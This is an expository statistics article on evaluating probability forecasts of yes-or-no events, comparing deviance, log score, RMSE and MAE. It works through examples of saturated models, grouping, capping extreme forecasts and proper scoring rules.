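# Scoring Probability Forecasts of Yes-or-No Events with Deviance, RMSE and MAE

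## Forecasts, outcomes and observed proportions

A probability forecast of a yes-or-no event gives the likelihood of the event as a number from 0 to 1. Weather services publish such forecasts for rain, and doctors make them for a patient's survival. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) also mentions solar flares, spam email and reoffending by criminal defendants. The event later happens or does not, and judging the forecasts then requires a way to measure the distance between a number like 0.7 and a yes or no.

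Three measures are widely used. Deviance comes from fitting statistical models and uses logarithms of probabilities. Root mean squared error (RMSE) and mean absolute error (MAE) use ordinary differences, and people apply them to forecasts of nearly anything, from sales to temperatures. Which of two forecasters scores better can depend on the measure. The scores also depend on whether one compares the forecasts with single events or with the share of events in a group that happened.

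### What one outcome can show

A single outcome can refute a probability forecast only if the forecast was exactly 0 or exactly 1. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of snow tomorrow and the day stays dry. The forecast may still have been right, because three in ten days with a true 70% chance of snow stay dry. Snow would not have proved the forecast right either, because it would also have been consistent with a forecast of 40% or 95%.

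More outcomes give a better estimate of the true chance, but the improvement is slow. If ten independent events each have a true chance of 70%, exactly seven of them happen only about 27% of the time. If the true chance is 50%, seven or more still happen about 17% of the time, so a record of seven in ten hardly distinguishes the two cases. With 100 events and a true chance of 70%, between 61 and 79 happen about 96% of the time, which is usually enough to rule out a true chance of 50%, but not 65%.

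*Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) compares a forecaster who picks the right winner 75% of the time with a pundit who flips a coin. After one election, the forecaster has a 37.5% chance of being ahead, a 12.5% chance of being behind and a 50% chance of being tied. The forecaster's chance of being ahead passes 95% only after 24 presidential elections, or 96 years.

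Having fifty state results per election helps less than one would hope in judging a forecaster's accuracy, because polling errors tend to run in the same direction across states. Grimmer and colleagues show that the uncertainty about that accuracy contains the term σ²ρ/T, where σ² is the variance of a single result, ρ is the correlation between two states in the same year and T is the number of elections. Adding states does not reduce that term, so what matters is the number of reasonably separate events.

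Forecasters judge a record in one of two ways. They average some measure of error over many events, or they group the events and check whether the share that happened matches the forecasts. If it does, the forecasts are calibrated. In an example from the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), it snows on 90% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster announces a 90% chance of snow. Statisticians have many competing definitions of calibration for forecasts of quantities or of several classes, but *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) points out that many of them coincide when the outcome is a yes or a no.

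### Outcomes, groups and the base rate

The outcome of an event is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A group is any chosen set of events, and its observed proportion is the share of them that happened. The base rate is the observed proportion for all events in the record.

If 1, 10, 25 and 40 events happen in four groups of 50, the observed proportions are 0.02, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. The base rate is 0.38, because 76 of the 200 events happened. It equals the average of the four proportions because the groups are the same size. When group sizes differ, the two values can differ. The textbook chapter *Logistic regression* has a table in which 9 of 21 treated cases and 7 of 24 controls were successes. The base rate there is 16/45, or 0.356, while the average of the two proportions is 0.360.

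Comparison with outcomes and comparison with proportions have been neighbours for a long time. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, did both within three pages for the US Weather Bureau. He first took ten forecasts of rain, compared each with its own outcome and averaged the squared differences. The result is 0.095 on today's scale. (Brier printed 0.19, since he counted the error on "rain" and the equal error on "no rain" separately, which doubles every score.) He then sorted a longer series of 85 forecasts into five ranges of stated probability and set each range against the proportion of rainy cases in it:

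| Forecast probability of rain | Observed proportion |
| --- | --- |
| 0.00–0.19 | 0.07 |
| 0.20–0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.40–0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.60–0.79 | 0.40 |
| 0.80–1.00 | 0.50 |

The proportions rise with the forecasts, so the forecaster could tell wetter occasions from drier ones. But when the forecaster was at least 80% sure of rain, it rained half the time. A reader could not have seen that pattern in the ten separate squared errors. As Brier recognized, though, forecasts can match the observed proportions in such a table without being useful. Someone who forecasts the base rate every day can match the observed proportion perfectly without helping anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

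### Log-likelihood and two reference models

The likelihood of a set of forecasts is the probability that they jointly gave to what happened. Suppose a forecaster gives one event a probability of 0.7 and another a probability of 0.2, and the first happens while the second does not. The forecaster gave 0.7 to the first result and 0.8 to the second. If the events are independent, the likelihood is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of that number:

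ln 0.7 + ln 0.8 = −0.357 − 0.223 = −0.580

Someone who said 0.5 both times gets ln 0.25 = −1.386, which is lower and therefore worse. The ceiling is zero, for a forecaster who gave probability 1 to everything that happened and 0 to everything that did not. For a group of n events with one common forecast p, of which k happened, the log-likelihood is

k ln p + (n − k) ln(1 − p)

This number is hard to interpret on its own because it falls as the record gets longer, no matter how good the forecaster is. Statisticians therefore place it between two reference points.

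The lower one is the null model, which gives every event the base rate. A course handout from the University of Colorado Denver uses an example of 100 simulated events, 46 of which happened. The null model gives each event 0.46, and its log-likelihood is 46 ln 0.46 + 54 ln 0.54 = −68.99. The simulation used a true probability of 0.40, which has a log-likelihood of −69.73 on the same data. The null model scores slightly better because its forecast is calculated from the outcomes, and no other constant forecast can do better on those data. Brier made the same point with a weather example in which it rained on three of ten occasions. The best constant forecast was 0.3, but a forecaster could not have known that in advance and would have had to rely on climate records.

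The upper one is the saturated model, which has one free probability per group and so reproduces every observed proportion exactly. For the four groups above, it gives 0.02, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. Rodríguez describes it in his lecture notes as a model with one parameter for each observation, so its probabilities depend on what counts as an observation. If each event counts as a separate observation, the model gives a probability of 1 to events that happened and 0 to those that didn't, as *Deviance and model fit* illustrates, and its log-likelihood is zero.

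### The three measures

Write pᵢ for a forecast, yᵢ for the outcome or observed proportion that one compares it with, and N for the number of comparisons.

Deviance = 2 × (log-likelihood of the saturated model − log-likelihood of the forecasts)

Deviance is twice the amount by which the forecasts fall short of the best log-likelihood that the grouping allows.

RMSE = √[ (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)² ]

RMSE squares each difference, averages the squares and takes the root, which brings the result back to the scale of probabilities.

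MAE = (1/N) Σ |pᵢ − yᵢ|

MAE is the average size of the differences, regardless of their sign.

When each yᵢ is a single outcome, the mean squared difference under the root in RMSE is the modern form of the Brier score. The corresponding quantity for likelihood is the log score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. These measures have different scales, as a single 70% forecast of snow shows. If it snows, the absolute error is 0.30, the squared error is 0.09, and the log score, calculated in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, is 0.357. If it does not snow, they are 0.70, 0.49 and 1.204.

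### Outcome level and proportion level

An outcome-level comparison measures each forecast against a 0 or a 1, while a proportion-level comparison measures it against the observed proportion of a group, usually with more weight for larger groups. The formulas for RMSE and MAE look the same in both cases, so it is easy to miss how much the two comparisons differ.

If a forecaster gave 0.80 to every event in the group where 40 of 50 happened, the error at the proportion level is zero. At the outcome level, the forecast is off by 0.20 for the 40 events that happened and by 0.80 for the 10 that did not, so MAE is 0.32 and RMSE is 0.40. These errors are above zero even though nothing is wrong with the forecast, because outcome-level measures include the scatter of single outcomes around their proportion.

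An example in Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* shows how large this part can be. Each of its 64 forecasts is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The mean squared difference is 0.199 from the outcomes and 0.012 from the observed proportions of the five groups. The corresponding RMSEs are 0.45 and 0.11. Almost all of the 0.199 is scatter within the groups, which a forecaster can't remove without treating events in the same group differently.

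Deviance also changes with the level of aggregation, because the saturated model changes. In *Goodness of Fit and the Deviance*, Huang uses 220 falls from seven floors to fit a model that predicts whether a fall was fatal based on the floor. The deviance is 8.5 with one row of data per floor and 202.3 with one row per fall, although the fitted probabilities are identical. A reader who saw 202.3 without knowing how the data were grouped could easily mistake a decent model for a terrible one.

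How quickly a better forecaster pulls ahead can depend on whether absolute error is measured against each outcome or against the observed proportion. In another simulation, Grimmer and colleagues give a candidate a 0.89 probability of winning each election and ask how long a perfectly calibrated forecaster needs for a 95% chance of a better record than a rival who says 0.85. Their answer is 2,588 years under both absolute error and Brier score. The two measures can agree if absolute error means the distance between the forecast and the proportion of elections won. If it is measured outcome by outcome, 0.89 beats 0.85 as soon as wins outnumber losses, because each win favours the higher forecast by 0.04 and each loss favours the lower one by the same amount. The chance of that first passes 95% after three elections, or 12 years. This speed is not an advantage, because a forecaster who said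 0.99 would pull ahead of the calibrated one in the same way.

### Where the groups come from

Some groups, such as Huang's floors or the arms of a clinical trial, exist before anyone makes a forecast. They stay the same whoever does the forecasting, so all forecasters face the same observed proportions. One can always break grouped data down into single events. But grouping single events may be impossible, as *Logistic regression* notes, because events that differ in every recorded respect have no natural group.

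The alternative is to form the groups from the forecasts themselves, as Brier did with his five ranges. This is easy if a forecaster uses only a few round numbers. Statistical models, however, tend to give nearly every event a different probability, so the analyst has to divide the scale into bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, call the usual procedure "binning and counting" and show that its results can depend heavily on the choice of bins. They used the same daily rain forecasts and outcomes for Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016 to plot observed proportions against forecasts with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the three plots look drastically different.

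Researchers also combine the two methods. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) uses a proportion as the observed value for each forecast, namely the share of grid points in an 11-by-11 square where the event occurred. It then sorts the forecasts into 101 narrow bins by stated probability. Because most of the forecasts are close to zero, it merges bins to get enough cases in each, but no merged bin spans more than 0.1.

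If a contest bins events by forecast, two forecasters who sort the same events differently will have different groups, and therefore different observed proportions to match.

### Three forecasters

Now let three people forecast the 200 events in the four groups above. Each gives a single probability to all the events in a group:

| Group | Events that happened, of 50 | Observed proportion | A | B | C |
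| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Each forecaster gives a different forecast for each of the four groups, so sorting the events by forecast produces the same four groups for all three forecasters and avoids the problem with bins.

A matches the observed proportion in three groups. In the first group, its forecast was 1 in 500 and the events happened at a rate of 1 in 50, so it was off by only 0.018 but too low by a factor of ten. B is off only in the last group, by 0.06, where its forecast implied 43 occurrences and there were 40. C is never off by more than 0.03, but it is off by that much in three of the four groups.

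Some of this could be due to chance. If A's 0.002 were the true probability, at least one of the 50 events would happen about 10% of the time. If B's 0.86 were the true probability, 40 or fewer of 50 events would happen about 15% of the time. A's forecasts imply 75.1 occurrences in all, B's 79 and C's 80.5, and the actual total was 76. But a close total is not enough to show that forecasts are good, because the null model matches the total exactly without distinguishing between the groups.

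Which of the three forecasters is best may depend on which events matter to the user. An insurer who covers the rare events in the first group might find A's tenfold error alarming, but someone who plans staffing around the common events in the fourth group would prefer A's forecasts to B's.

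## Deviance and the saturated model

On the 200 events above, C has a deviance of 0.75, B of 1.35 and A of 2.82. Lower is better, so C ranks first. The null model, which gives every event a probability of 0.38, has a deviance of 86.43. All four deviances come from one formula, which can be derived from the binomial distribution in a few lines.

### From the binomial likelihood to the deviance

Suppose a forecaster gives the same probability p to each of n independent events. The probability that exactly k of them happen is then

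(n choose k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where "n choose k" counts the ways of picking which k events happen. The logarithm is

ln(n choose k) + k ln p + (n − k) ln(1 − p)

The last two terms are the log-likelihood of the group. The first does not depend on the forecast.

The saturated model uses whatever value of p makes this expression largest. The slope with respect to p is k/p − (n − k)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = k/n, so the best value is the observed proportion. Now put k/n in place of p to get the saturated log-likelihood, and subtract the forecaster's log-likelihood from it. The first term cancels. Doubling what remains and adding up over the groups gives

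D = 2 Σ { k ln[k / (np)] + (n − k) ln[(n − k) / (n(1 − p))] }

A term with a count of zero contributes zero. The forecast implies np occurrences, so Rodríguez, in *Generalized Linear Models*, shortens the formula to twice the sum of "observed times the log of observed over expected", taken over both occurrences and non-occurrences.

A's forecast of 0.002 for the first group implies 0.1 occurrences and 49.9 non-occurrences, and the actual counts were 1 and 49. The two terms are 1 × ln(1/0.1) = 2.303 and 49 × ln(49/49.9) = −0.892. They add up to 1.411, which doubles to 2.82. A matched the other three groups exactly, so they add nothing. The same calculation for everyone gives:

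| Group | Observed proportion | Null model | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.02 | 38.98 | 2.82 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 7.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 2.97 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 36.93 | 0 | 1.35 | 0.31 |
| Total | | 86.43 | 2.82 | 1.35 | 0.75 |

The total for the null model is the null deviance, and the totals for A, B and C are their residual deviances.

Efron's *One-parameter Exponential Families* presents a formula of Hoeffding's that makes these totals easier to interpret. The likelihood of any set of forecasts equals the saturated likelihood multiplied by e^(−D/2), so the outcomes were 4.1 times as probable under the observed proportions as under A's forecasts, 2.0 times as probable as under B's and 1.5 times as probable as under C's. For the null model the factor is about 6 × 10¹⁸. One can compare two forecasters in the same way. The outcomes were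 2.8 times as probable under C's forecasts as under A's, which is fairly weak evidence for preferring C, and different luck in the first group could easily have reversed it.

The factor of 2 is included so that, for a measurement with normally distributed error of variance 1, the deviance equals the squared difference between the measurement and its predicted value. The textbook chapter *Deviance* shows that in ordinary linear regression, the residual deviance is then the residual sum of squares and the null deviance is the total sum of squares. Deviance extends these two quantities to data whose likelihood does not naturally lead to squared differences.

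### A weighted distance between proportions

Write y for the observed proportion k/n. Then k = ny, and the formula becomes

D = 2 Σ n { y ln(y/p) + (1 − y) ln[(1 − y)/(1 − p)] }

The expression in braces is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the forecast p to the observed proportion y, a standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another. So the deviance is the sum of these divergences, each weighted by twice the number of events in its group. A 1987 abstract by Hastie, reproduced in the note *“A Closer Look at the Deviance” by T. Hastie* (2024), describes this divergence as a useful link between least squares and maximum likelihood.

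The divergence is never negative, because ln x is at most x − 1. The negative of the divergence, y ln(p/y) + (1 − y) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − y)], is therefore at most (p − y) + [(1 − p) − (1 − y)] = 0. Equality requires p = y, so a forecaster who gives one probability per group has zero deviance only if every probability matches the group's observed proportion.

Unlike an ordinary distance, the divergence changes if one swaps the forecast and observed proportions. In a group of 500 events, the deviance is 28.2 if the forecast is 0.002 and ten events happen, but 13.6 if the forecast is 0.02 and one event happens. The forecast differs from the observed proportion by 0.018 in both cases, but the deviance is about twice as large when the forecast is too low as when it is too high.

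Because of the weights, the deviance also grows with the length of the record. If the record were ten times as long and the proportions and forecasts stayed the same, every deviance in the table would be ten times as large, and A's would be 28.2. A's forecasts would be no further from the observed proportions, but there would be far more evidence that the gap was real. Dividing the deviance by the number of events makes records of different lengths comparable, but the undivided deviance is the one to use when testing whether chance could explain the gap.

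### Single outcomes and the log score

At the outcome level the saturated log-likelihood is zero, so only the forecaster's half of the formula remains. An event that happened contributes −2 ln p and an event that did not contributes −2 ln(1 − p). These are twice the log scores of the forecasts:

Deviance at the outcome level = 2 × the sum of the log scores

The 70% forecast of snow adds 0.713 to the deviance if it snows (a log score of 0.357) and 2.408 if it does not (a log score of 1.204).

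This shortcut works because the outcomes are recorded one by one. In *GLM output for deviance and loglikelihood* (2011), an exchange on the mailing list of the statistical software R, Pollock checked whether it also works for outcomes with three classes. He fitted a model with a separate parameter for each of ten outcomes and got a deviance of 0.00017, which differs from zero only because the fitting algorithm stopped early. But with grouped counts, the saturated log-likelihood is usually below zero, so minus twice the log-likelihood no longer equals the deviance.

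The log score came into statistics from a different direction. The statistician I. J. Good proposed it in 1952 in *Rational Decisions*, a paper on how to choose well under uncertainty that was later reprinted with an introduction by Lindley (1992), *Introduction to Good (1952) Rational Decisions*. Its main attraction is that honesty pays. Let q be the true probability of an event and p the forecast. The expected log score is

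−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

If the true probability is p, the expected log score of a forecast q exceeds that of the honest forecast p by exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q. The divergence is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so any other forecast does worse on average. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. If the true chance of snow is 70%, a forecaster who announces 70% can expect a log score of 0.611, while one who announces 90% can expect 0.765.

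Averaged over the 200 events, the log scores are 0.455 for A, 0.451 for B, 0.450 for C and 0.664 for the null model. Forecasting the observed proportions would have scored 0.448. The three forecasters look almost identical on this scale because most of each average comes from variation in individual outcomes, which affects all three equally.

### Forecasts of 0 and 1, and capping

As p approaches 0, −ln p grows without limit. The log score and the deviance are therefore infinite if a forecaster gives a probability of 0 to an event that happens, or 1 to an event that doesn't. One such mistake ranks a forecaster below everyone who avoided it, however good their other forecasts were, and two forecasters who have each made one can't be ranked against each other.

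There is a case for giving a forecast of 0 an infinite score when the event occurs. A probability of 0 means that no evidence could ever make the event credible, and the occurrence refutes that. But an infinite score describes the error poorly if the forecaster entered 0 because a form accepts only whole percentages, or if a program rounded 0.0004 down to 0.

The usual remedy is to cap the forecasts. The scorer chooses a small number ε, raises every forecast below ε to ε and lowers every forecast above 1 − ε to 1 − ε. The worst possible log score is then −ln ε, which is 4.6 when ε is 0.01 and 6.9 when ε is 0.001.

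The choice of cap can decide the result. Suppose a fourth forecaster, D, had given 0 to the first group, where one of the 50 events happened, and had matched the other three groups exactly. Without a cap, D's deviance is infinite. With one, it depends on ε as follows:

| Cap | A's deviance | D's deviance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.82 | Infinite |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.82 | 59.27 |
| 0.001 | 2.82 | 4.11 |
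| 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

A cap of 10⁻¹⁵ prevents the error message but still gives D a penalty large enough to dominate most records. With a cap of 0.01, A and D get the same score, because the scorer treats both as having said 0.01. Both move ahead of B and C, whose forecasts the cap doesn't affect. Among the original three, A goes from last to first, though no one changed a forecast. Anyone who caps forecasts should fix ε before seeing the outcomes and report it with the scores.

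Capping also weakens the incentive to be precise about rare events. If the true probability is below ε, forecasting it honestly still gives the best expected score, but so does any other forecast between 0 and ε. The capped score is therefore proper but not strictly proper. If ε is 0.01 or more, forecasters get no credit for telling 1-in-1,000 events from 1-in-100 events. Without the cap, replacing correct forecasts with 0.01 for 1,000 events that each have a true probability of 0.001 raises the expected deviance by about 13.5.

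Whether that loss matters depends on what the forecasts are for. The course notes *Scoring Rules* note that the log score's sensitivity at small probabilities can be good or bad, depending on what the scorer wants to reward, and that a scorer may reasonably accept an "almost proper" rule to gain something else, such as a score that forecasters find intuitive. A modest cap does little harm to a weather office with many routine forecasts, but a cap of 0.01 would remove most of what the score is supposed to measure for an insurer of rare disasters.

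### Deviance explained at two levels

A deviance of 2.82 sounds small, but only in relation to something. The null deviance provides a scale:

Deviance explained = 1 − residual deviance / null deviance

This measure places a model on a line between the null model, at 0, and the saturated model, at 1. Many programs report it as a kind of R², by analogy with linear regression, but *Deviance* warns that it is not a percentage of variance explained and has no connection with a correlation coefficient.

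For A, B and C, the deviance explained is 96.7%, 98.4% and 99.1%. All three sound excellent. But now treat each of the 200 events as a separate observation. The saturated log-likelihood rises from −89.60 to zero, which adds 2 × 89.60 = 179.20 to every deviance:

| | Deviance, four groups | Deviance, 200 outcomes | Explained, four groups | Explained, 200 outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Null model | 86.43 | 265.63 | 0% | 0% |
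| A | 2.82 | 182.02 | 96.7% | 31.5% |
| B | 1.35 | 180.55 | 98.4% | 32.0% |
| C | 0.75 | 179.95 | 99.1% | 32.3% |

Both percentages come from the same forecasts and outcomes. The group-level percentage measures how much of the variation between groups the forecasts captured, which was nearly all of it. The outcome-level percentage measures how much of the uncertainty about single events they removed. Even the exact observed proportions would have explained only 32.5% at this level, because they do not account for the scatter within the groups.

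The software company Minitab similarly warns users, in *Model summary table for Fit Binary Logistic Model and Binary Logistic Regression*, to compare the deviance explained only between models that use the same data format. In Minitab's *How data formats affect goodness-of-fit in binary logistic regression*, the deviance explained is about 96% for data with many trials per row and about 56% with one trial per row.

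That second help page also says that deviance explained always lies between 0% and 100%. This is true of a model that includes a constant and is fitted by maximum likelihood to the same data it is scored on, because it can do no worse than predicting the base rate for every event. Forecasts that were not fitted to the data can score below 0%. Someone who gave 0.5 to all 200 events would have a group-level deviance of 98.06, and the deviance explained would be −13% at the group level and −4% at the outcome level. A fitted model can also score below 0% on new data. In Minitab's example of an overfitted model, deviance explained stays positive but drops from 50.86% on the data used for fitting to 17.29% under ten-fold cross-validation, in which the analyst repeatedly fits the model to nine tenths of the data and scores it on the rest.

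### The saturated model depends on the grouping

The rise of 179.20 is the same for every forecaster, so it cancels in the difference between two deviances. C beats A by 2.07 at both levels. Grouping affects the size of a deviance and the percentage explained, but not the forecasters' ranking, as long as each forecaster gives a single probability to all the events in a group.

The formula for groups doesn't apply if a forecaster gives different probabilities to events in the same group. The summed log-likelihood of the separate forecasts can still be compared with that of the group-saturated model, but the resulting deviance may be negative. For example, a forecaster who guessed exactly which 25 events in the third group would happen would have a higher log-likelihood than a model that assigns 0.50 to every event in the group. It is therefore safer to calculate deviance at the outcome level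 when forecasts differ within a group.

Two deviances for one model, as with Huang's falls, regularly puzzle people who fit models. In one thread on the R mailing list, a user got 43.209 from 80 single yes-or-no results and 4.9204 from the same results entered as ten groups of eight. Dalgaard (2010), in *Different results in glm() probit model using vector vs. two-column matrix response*, explained that the program had no information that the 80 results came from ten homogeneous groups, so it used a bigger saturated model. To recover the smaller number, he suggested fitting a second model with a separate probability for each group and subtracting its deviance from the first model's. For this user's data, the second model's probabilities are the ten observed proportions, which have an outcome-level deviance of 38.289, and 43.209 − 38.289 = 4.920.

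What counts as an observation can be quite arbitrary. Venables (2011), in *Saturated model in binomial glm*, discussed a model of admissions for 4,526 applicants by sex and department. The user who raised the question had arranged the data in 24 rows, one for each combination of sex, department and result. Each row contained only admissions or only rejections, so the saturated model could still predict every applicant perfectly. The deviance was 5,187.49, the same as with one row per applicant. But R counted 17 degrees of freedom with 24 rows and 4,519 with one row per applicant, and the usual test of fit compares the deviance with that number.

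Venables correctly concluded that the saturated model depends on how the data are grouped. But he wrongly expected the same deviance from the most compact arrangement, which has one row of admission and rejection counts for each of the 12 combinations of sex and department. Those rows contain both outcomes, so the saturated log-likelihood is far below zero. With the dataset's published counts, the deviance is only about 20.2.

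According to SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure*, the software calculates a deviance for single-trial data only if the user specifies how to group them. Anyone who reports a deviance should also state the groups, because the deviance depends on them. For example, if all 200 events form a single group, the null model is the saturated model, and its deviance is zero.

### Degrees of freedom

Even forecasts equal to the true probabilities would not have zero deviance, because the observed proportions scatter around them. Each reasonably large group would add about 1 to the deviance on average. With groups that large, the deviance would approximately follow a chi-square distribution, whose average equals its number of degrees of freedom. The approximation can fail badly in small groups.

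For forecasts fixed before the outcomes, the number of degrees of freedom is the number of groups. A fitted model has fewer because each parameter lets it fit some of the scatter. Rodríguez's *Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* gives the rule as the number of groups minus the number of parameters, including the constant. With four groups, the null model has three degrees of freedom because it estimates only the base rate from the data. A logistic regression with a constant and one slope has two. The saturated model has none, and its deviance is always zero.

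If A, B and C made their forecasts in advance, each has four degrees of freedom. A set of true probabilities would have a deviance above A's 2.82 about 59% of the time, above B's 1.35 about 85% of the time and above C's 0.75 about 95% of the time. So these data do not refute any of the three, and C matched the observed proportions more closely than the true probabilities usually would. These percentages are rough because A's forecast implied only 0.1 occurrences in the first group, and B's and C's implied 1. Rodríguez quotes a rule of thumb that every expected count should exceed one and 80% should exceed five. The null model, with a deviance of 86.43 on three degrees of freedom, fits very badly.

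If C had instead chosen the forecasts after looking at the 200 outcomes, a deviance of 0.75 would not show skill, because anyone can get a deviance of zero by copying the observed proportions. The degrees of freedom correct for this, but only if the analyst counts every choice that the data influenced, including any models tried and dropped.

Efron describes a deviance test of predictions made without the test data. In November 1985 the Shakespeare scholar Gary Taylor found a 429-word poem in the Bodleian Library and attributed it to Shakespeare. Thisted and Efron used the known works to predict how many words in the poem Shakespeare would never have used before, how many he would have used once, and so on, in 11 categories. The data are counts, so the test uses the Poisson deviance, but the same reasoning applies to yes-or-no events. Because the predictions were not fitted to the poem, the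 test has 11 degrees of freedom, one for each category. The total deviance was 19.98, and a chi-square variable with 11 degrees of freedom exceeds that with probability 0.046.

Words that appear 20 to 29 times in the known works contributed more than a third of the total. The prediction was 10.77 such words, and the poem had 21. Thisted and Efron still thought the poem had at least some chance of being genuine, because the same analysis gave different results for known poems by other writers. The attribution is still controversial.

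### Explaining most of the deviance and fitting badly

A model can be far better than the null model and still be clearly wrong. Rodríguez's *Regression Diagnostics for Binary Data* gives an example with 16 groups of women, defined by age, education and whether they wanted more children. His logistic regression predicts whether a woman used contraception by adding up separate effects of the three characteristics, so the effect of one cannot depend on another.

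The null deviance is 165.8 on 15 degrees of freedom and the residual deviance is 29.92 on 10. The model therefore explains 82% of the deviance. But if it were correct, the residual deviance would be around 10, and a value as high as 29.92 would occur less than once in a thousand times. Three groups account for more than half of the excess-prone total:

| Women | Observed proportion using contraception | Fitted probability | Contribution to deviance |
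| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 25, more education, want no more children | 0.167 | 0.308 | 6.3 |
| 25–29, more education, want no more children | 0.293 | 0.397 | 4.3 |
| 40–49, less education, want more children | 0.146 | 0.315 | 6.2 |

The model overestimates contraceptive use in all three groups, and by a factor of two in the third. A clinic that used the fitted probabilities to plan supplies for these women would order far too much, and it could not have foreseen this from the 82%.

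The two findings are consistent because they involve different comparisons. Measures such as deviance explained compare a model with the null model, so, as Rodríguez notes, they do not necessarily measure goodness of fit. The null model in this example is very poor, so a model can be much better and still miss important patterns. Goodness of fit depends on how far the model remains from the saturated model, which the residual deviance measures.

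Conversely, a model can explain little of the deviance and still fit well. Rodríguez also fits a logistic regression for low birth weight to 189 births, with predictors including the mother's age, weight, smoking and medical history. The null deviance is 234.7 and the residual deviance is 201.4, so the model explains only 14% of the null deviance. Yet when he sorts the births into ten groups by fitted probability and compares the expected and actual numbers of low-weight births, he finds no evidence of a poor fit. The model's probabilities may be about right, even though low birth weight is hard to predict from these facts.

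### Why single outcomes cannot test a fitted logistic regression

Rodríguez had to group the 189 births by fitted probability because they had 182 different combinations of characteristics, so almost every combination occurred only once. Comparing the deviance of 201.4 with its 180 degrees of freedom would have been meaningless, because the residual deviance of a logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood to single outcomes depends only on the fitted probabilities.

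Let yᵢ be the outcome of event i, 0 or 1, and pᵢ its fitted probability. Logistic regression assumes that the log odds are a weighted sum of the predictors:

ln[pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)] = b₀ + b₁xᵢ₁ + b₂xᵢ₂ + …

Call the left-hand side hᵢ. Since the saturated log-likelihood is zero, the deviance is minus twice the log-likelihood of the model. One can write that log-likelihood as

Σ [ yᵢ hᵢ + ln(1 − pᵢ) ]

Maximum likelihood chooses the coefficients so that the slope of this sum with respect to each of them is zero. For coefficient bⱼ, the condition is

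Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢⱼ = 0

and for the constant b₀ it is Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0. The usual fitting algorithm, which Rodríguez sets out as a series of weighted regressions, settles down only when all these conditions hold.

Multiply each condition by its own coefficient and add them up. The weighted sum of the predictors is hᵢ, so the result is

Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) hᵢ = 0, or Σ yᵢ hᵢ = Σ pᵢ hᵢ

The outcomes appear in the log-likelihood only through Σ yᵢ hᵢ, which one can now replace with Σ pᵢ hᵢ. Writing hᵢ out again gives

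D = −2 Σ [ pᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ]

The formula no longer contains the outcomes yᵢ. They helped determine the fitted probabilities, but once those are known, the deviance gives no further information about how well they match the outcomes. It is low if the fitted probabilities are mostly near 0 or 1 and high if they are mostly near 0.5.

The null model, a logistic regression with only a constant, forecasts 0.38 for each of the 200 events. Its deviance is 265.63 at the outcome level and 86.43 at the group level. If the same 76 occurrences had been spread evenly, with 19 in each group of 50, the forecast would have matched every group's observed frequency exactly. The group-level deviance would then have been zero, but the outcome-level deviance would still have been 265.63.

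Minitab's help page has an example of the harm this can do. It fits a model of the correct form to the same 500 trials arranged in two ways, which give identical coefficients. With one trial per row, the residual deviance is 552.03 on 497 degrees of freedom, and the deviance test rejects the model (p = 0.044). With the trials in five groups of 100, the deviance is 3.78 on 2 degrees of freedom, and the test does not reject it (p = 0.151).

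The proof requires a model of the log odds whose coefficients were fitted to the same outcomes used for scoring. It does not hold exactly for other models, such as the probit regression in Dalgaard's thread. Forecasts made in advance, or a fitted model applied to new events, need not satisfy the conditions, and their outcome-level deviance does depend on how well they match what happened. Deviance can still be used to compare fitted models. If adding a predictor lowers the deviance by much more than chance would, the predictor is worth having, and the drop is the same however one groups the data.

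## Squared error and absolute error

Deviance requires a likelihood and a saturated model, while RMSE and MAE require only the differences between forecasts and outcomes. The choice between RMSE and MAE matters for single yes-or-no outcomes because a forecaster minimizes expected squared error by reporting the true probability, but minimizes expected absolute error by reporting 0 or 1.

### The best report under each error

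Write p for the true probability of an event and f for the forecast. The squared error is (1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it does not, so its expected value is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = f² − 2pf + p = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecast appears only in (f − p)², which is zero when f = p and positive otherwise. Squared error is therefore strictly proper, like the log score.

The expected absolute error is

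p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = p + f(1 − 2p)

This is a straight line in f. If p is below 0.5, the line rises and its lowest point is at f = 0. If p is above 0.5, the line falls and its lowest point is at f = 1. Only when p is exactly 0.5 is the line flat, and then every forecast has an expected error of 0.5. (The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* set this result as an exercise.) For a 70% chance of snow, the two formulas give:

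| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

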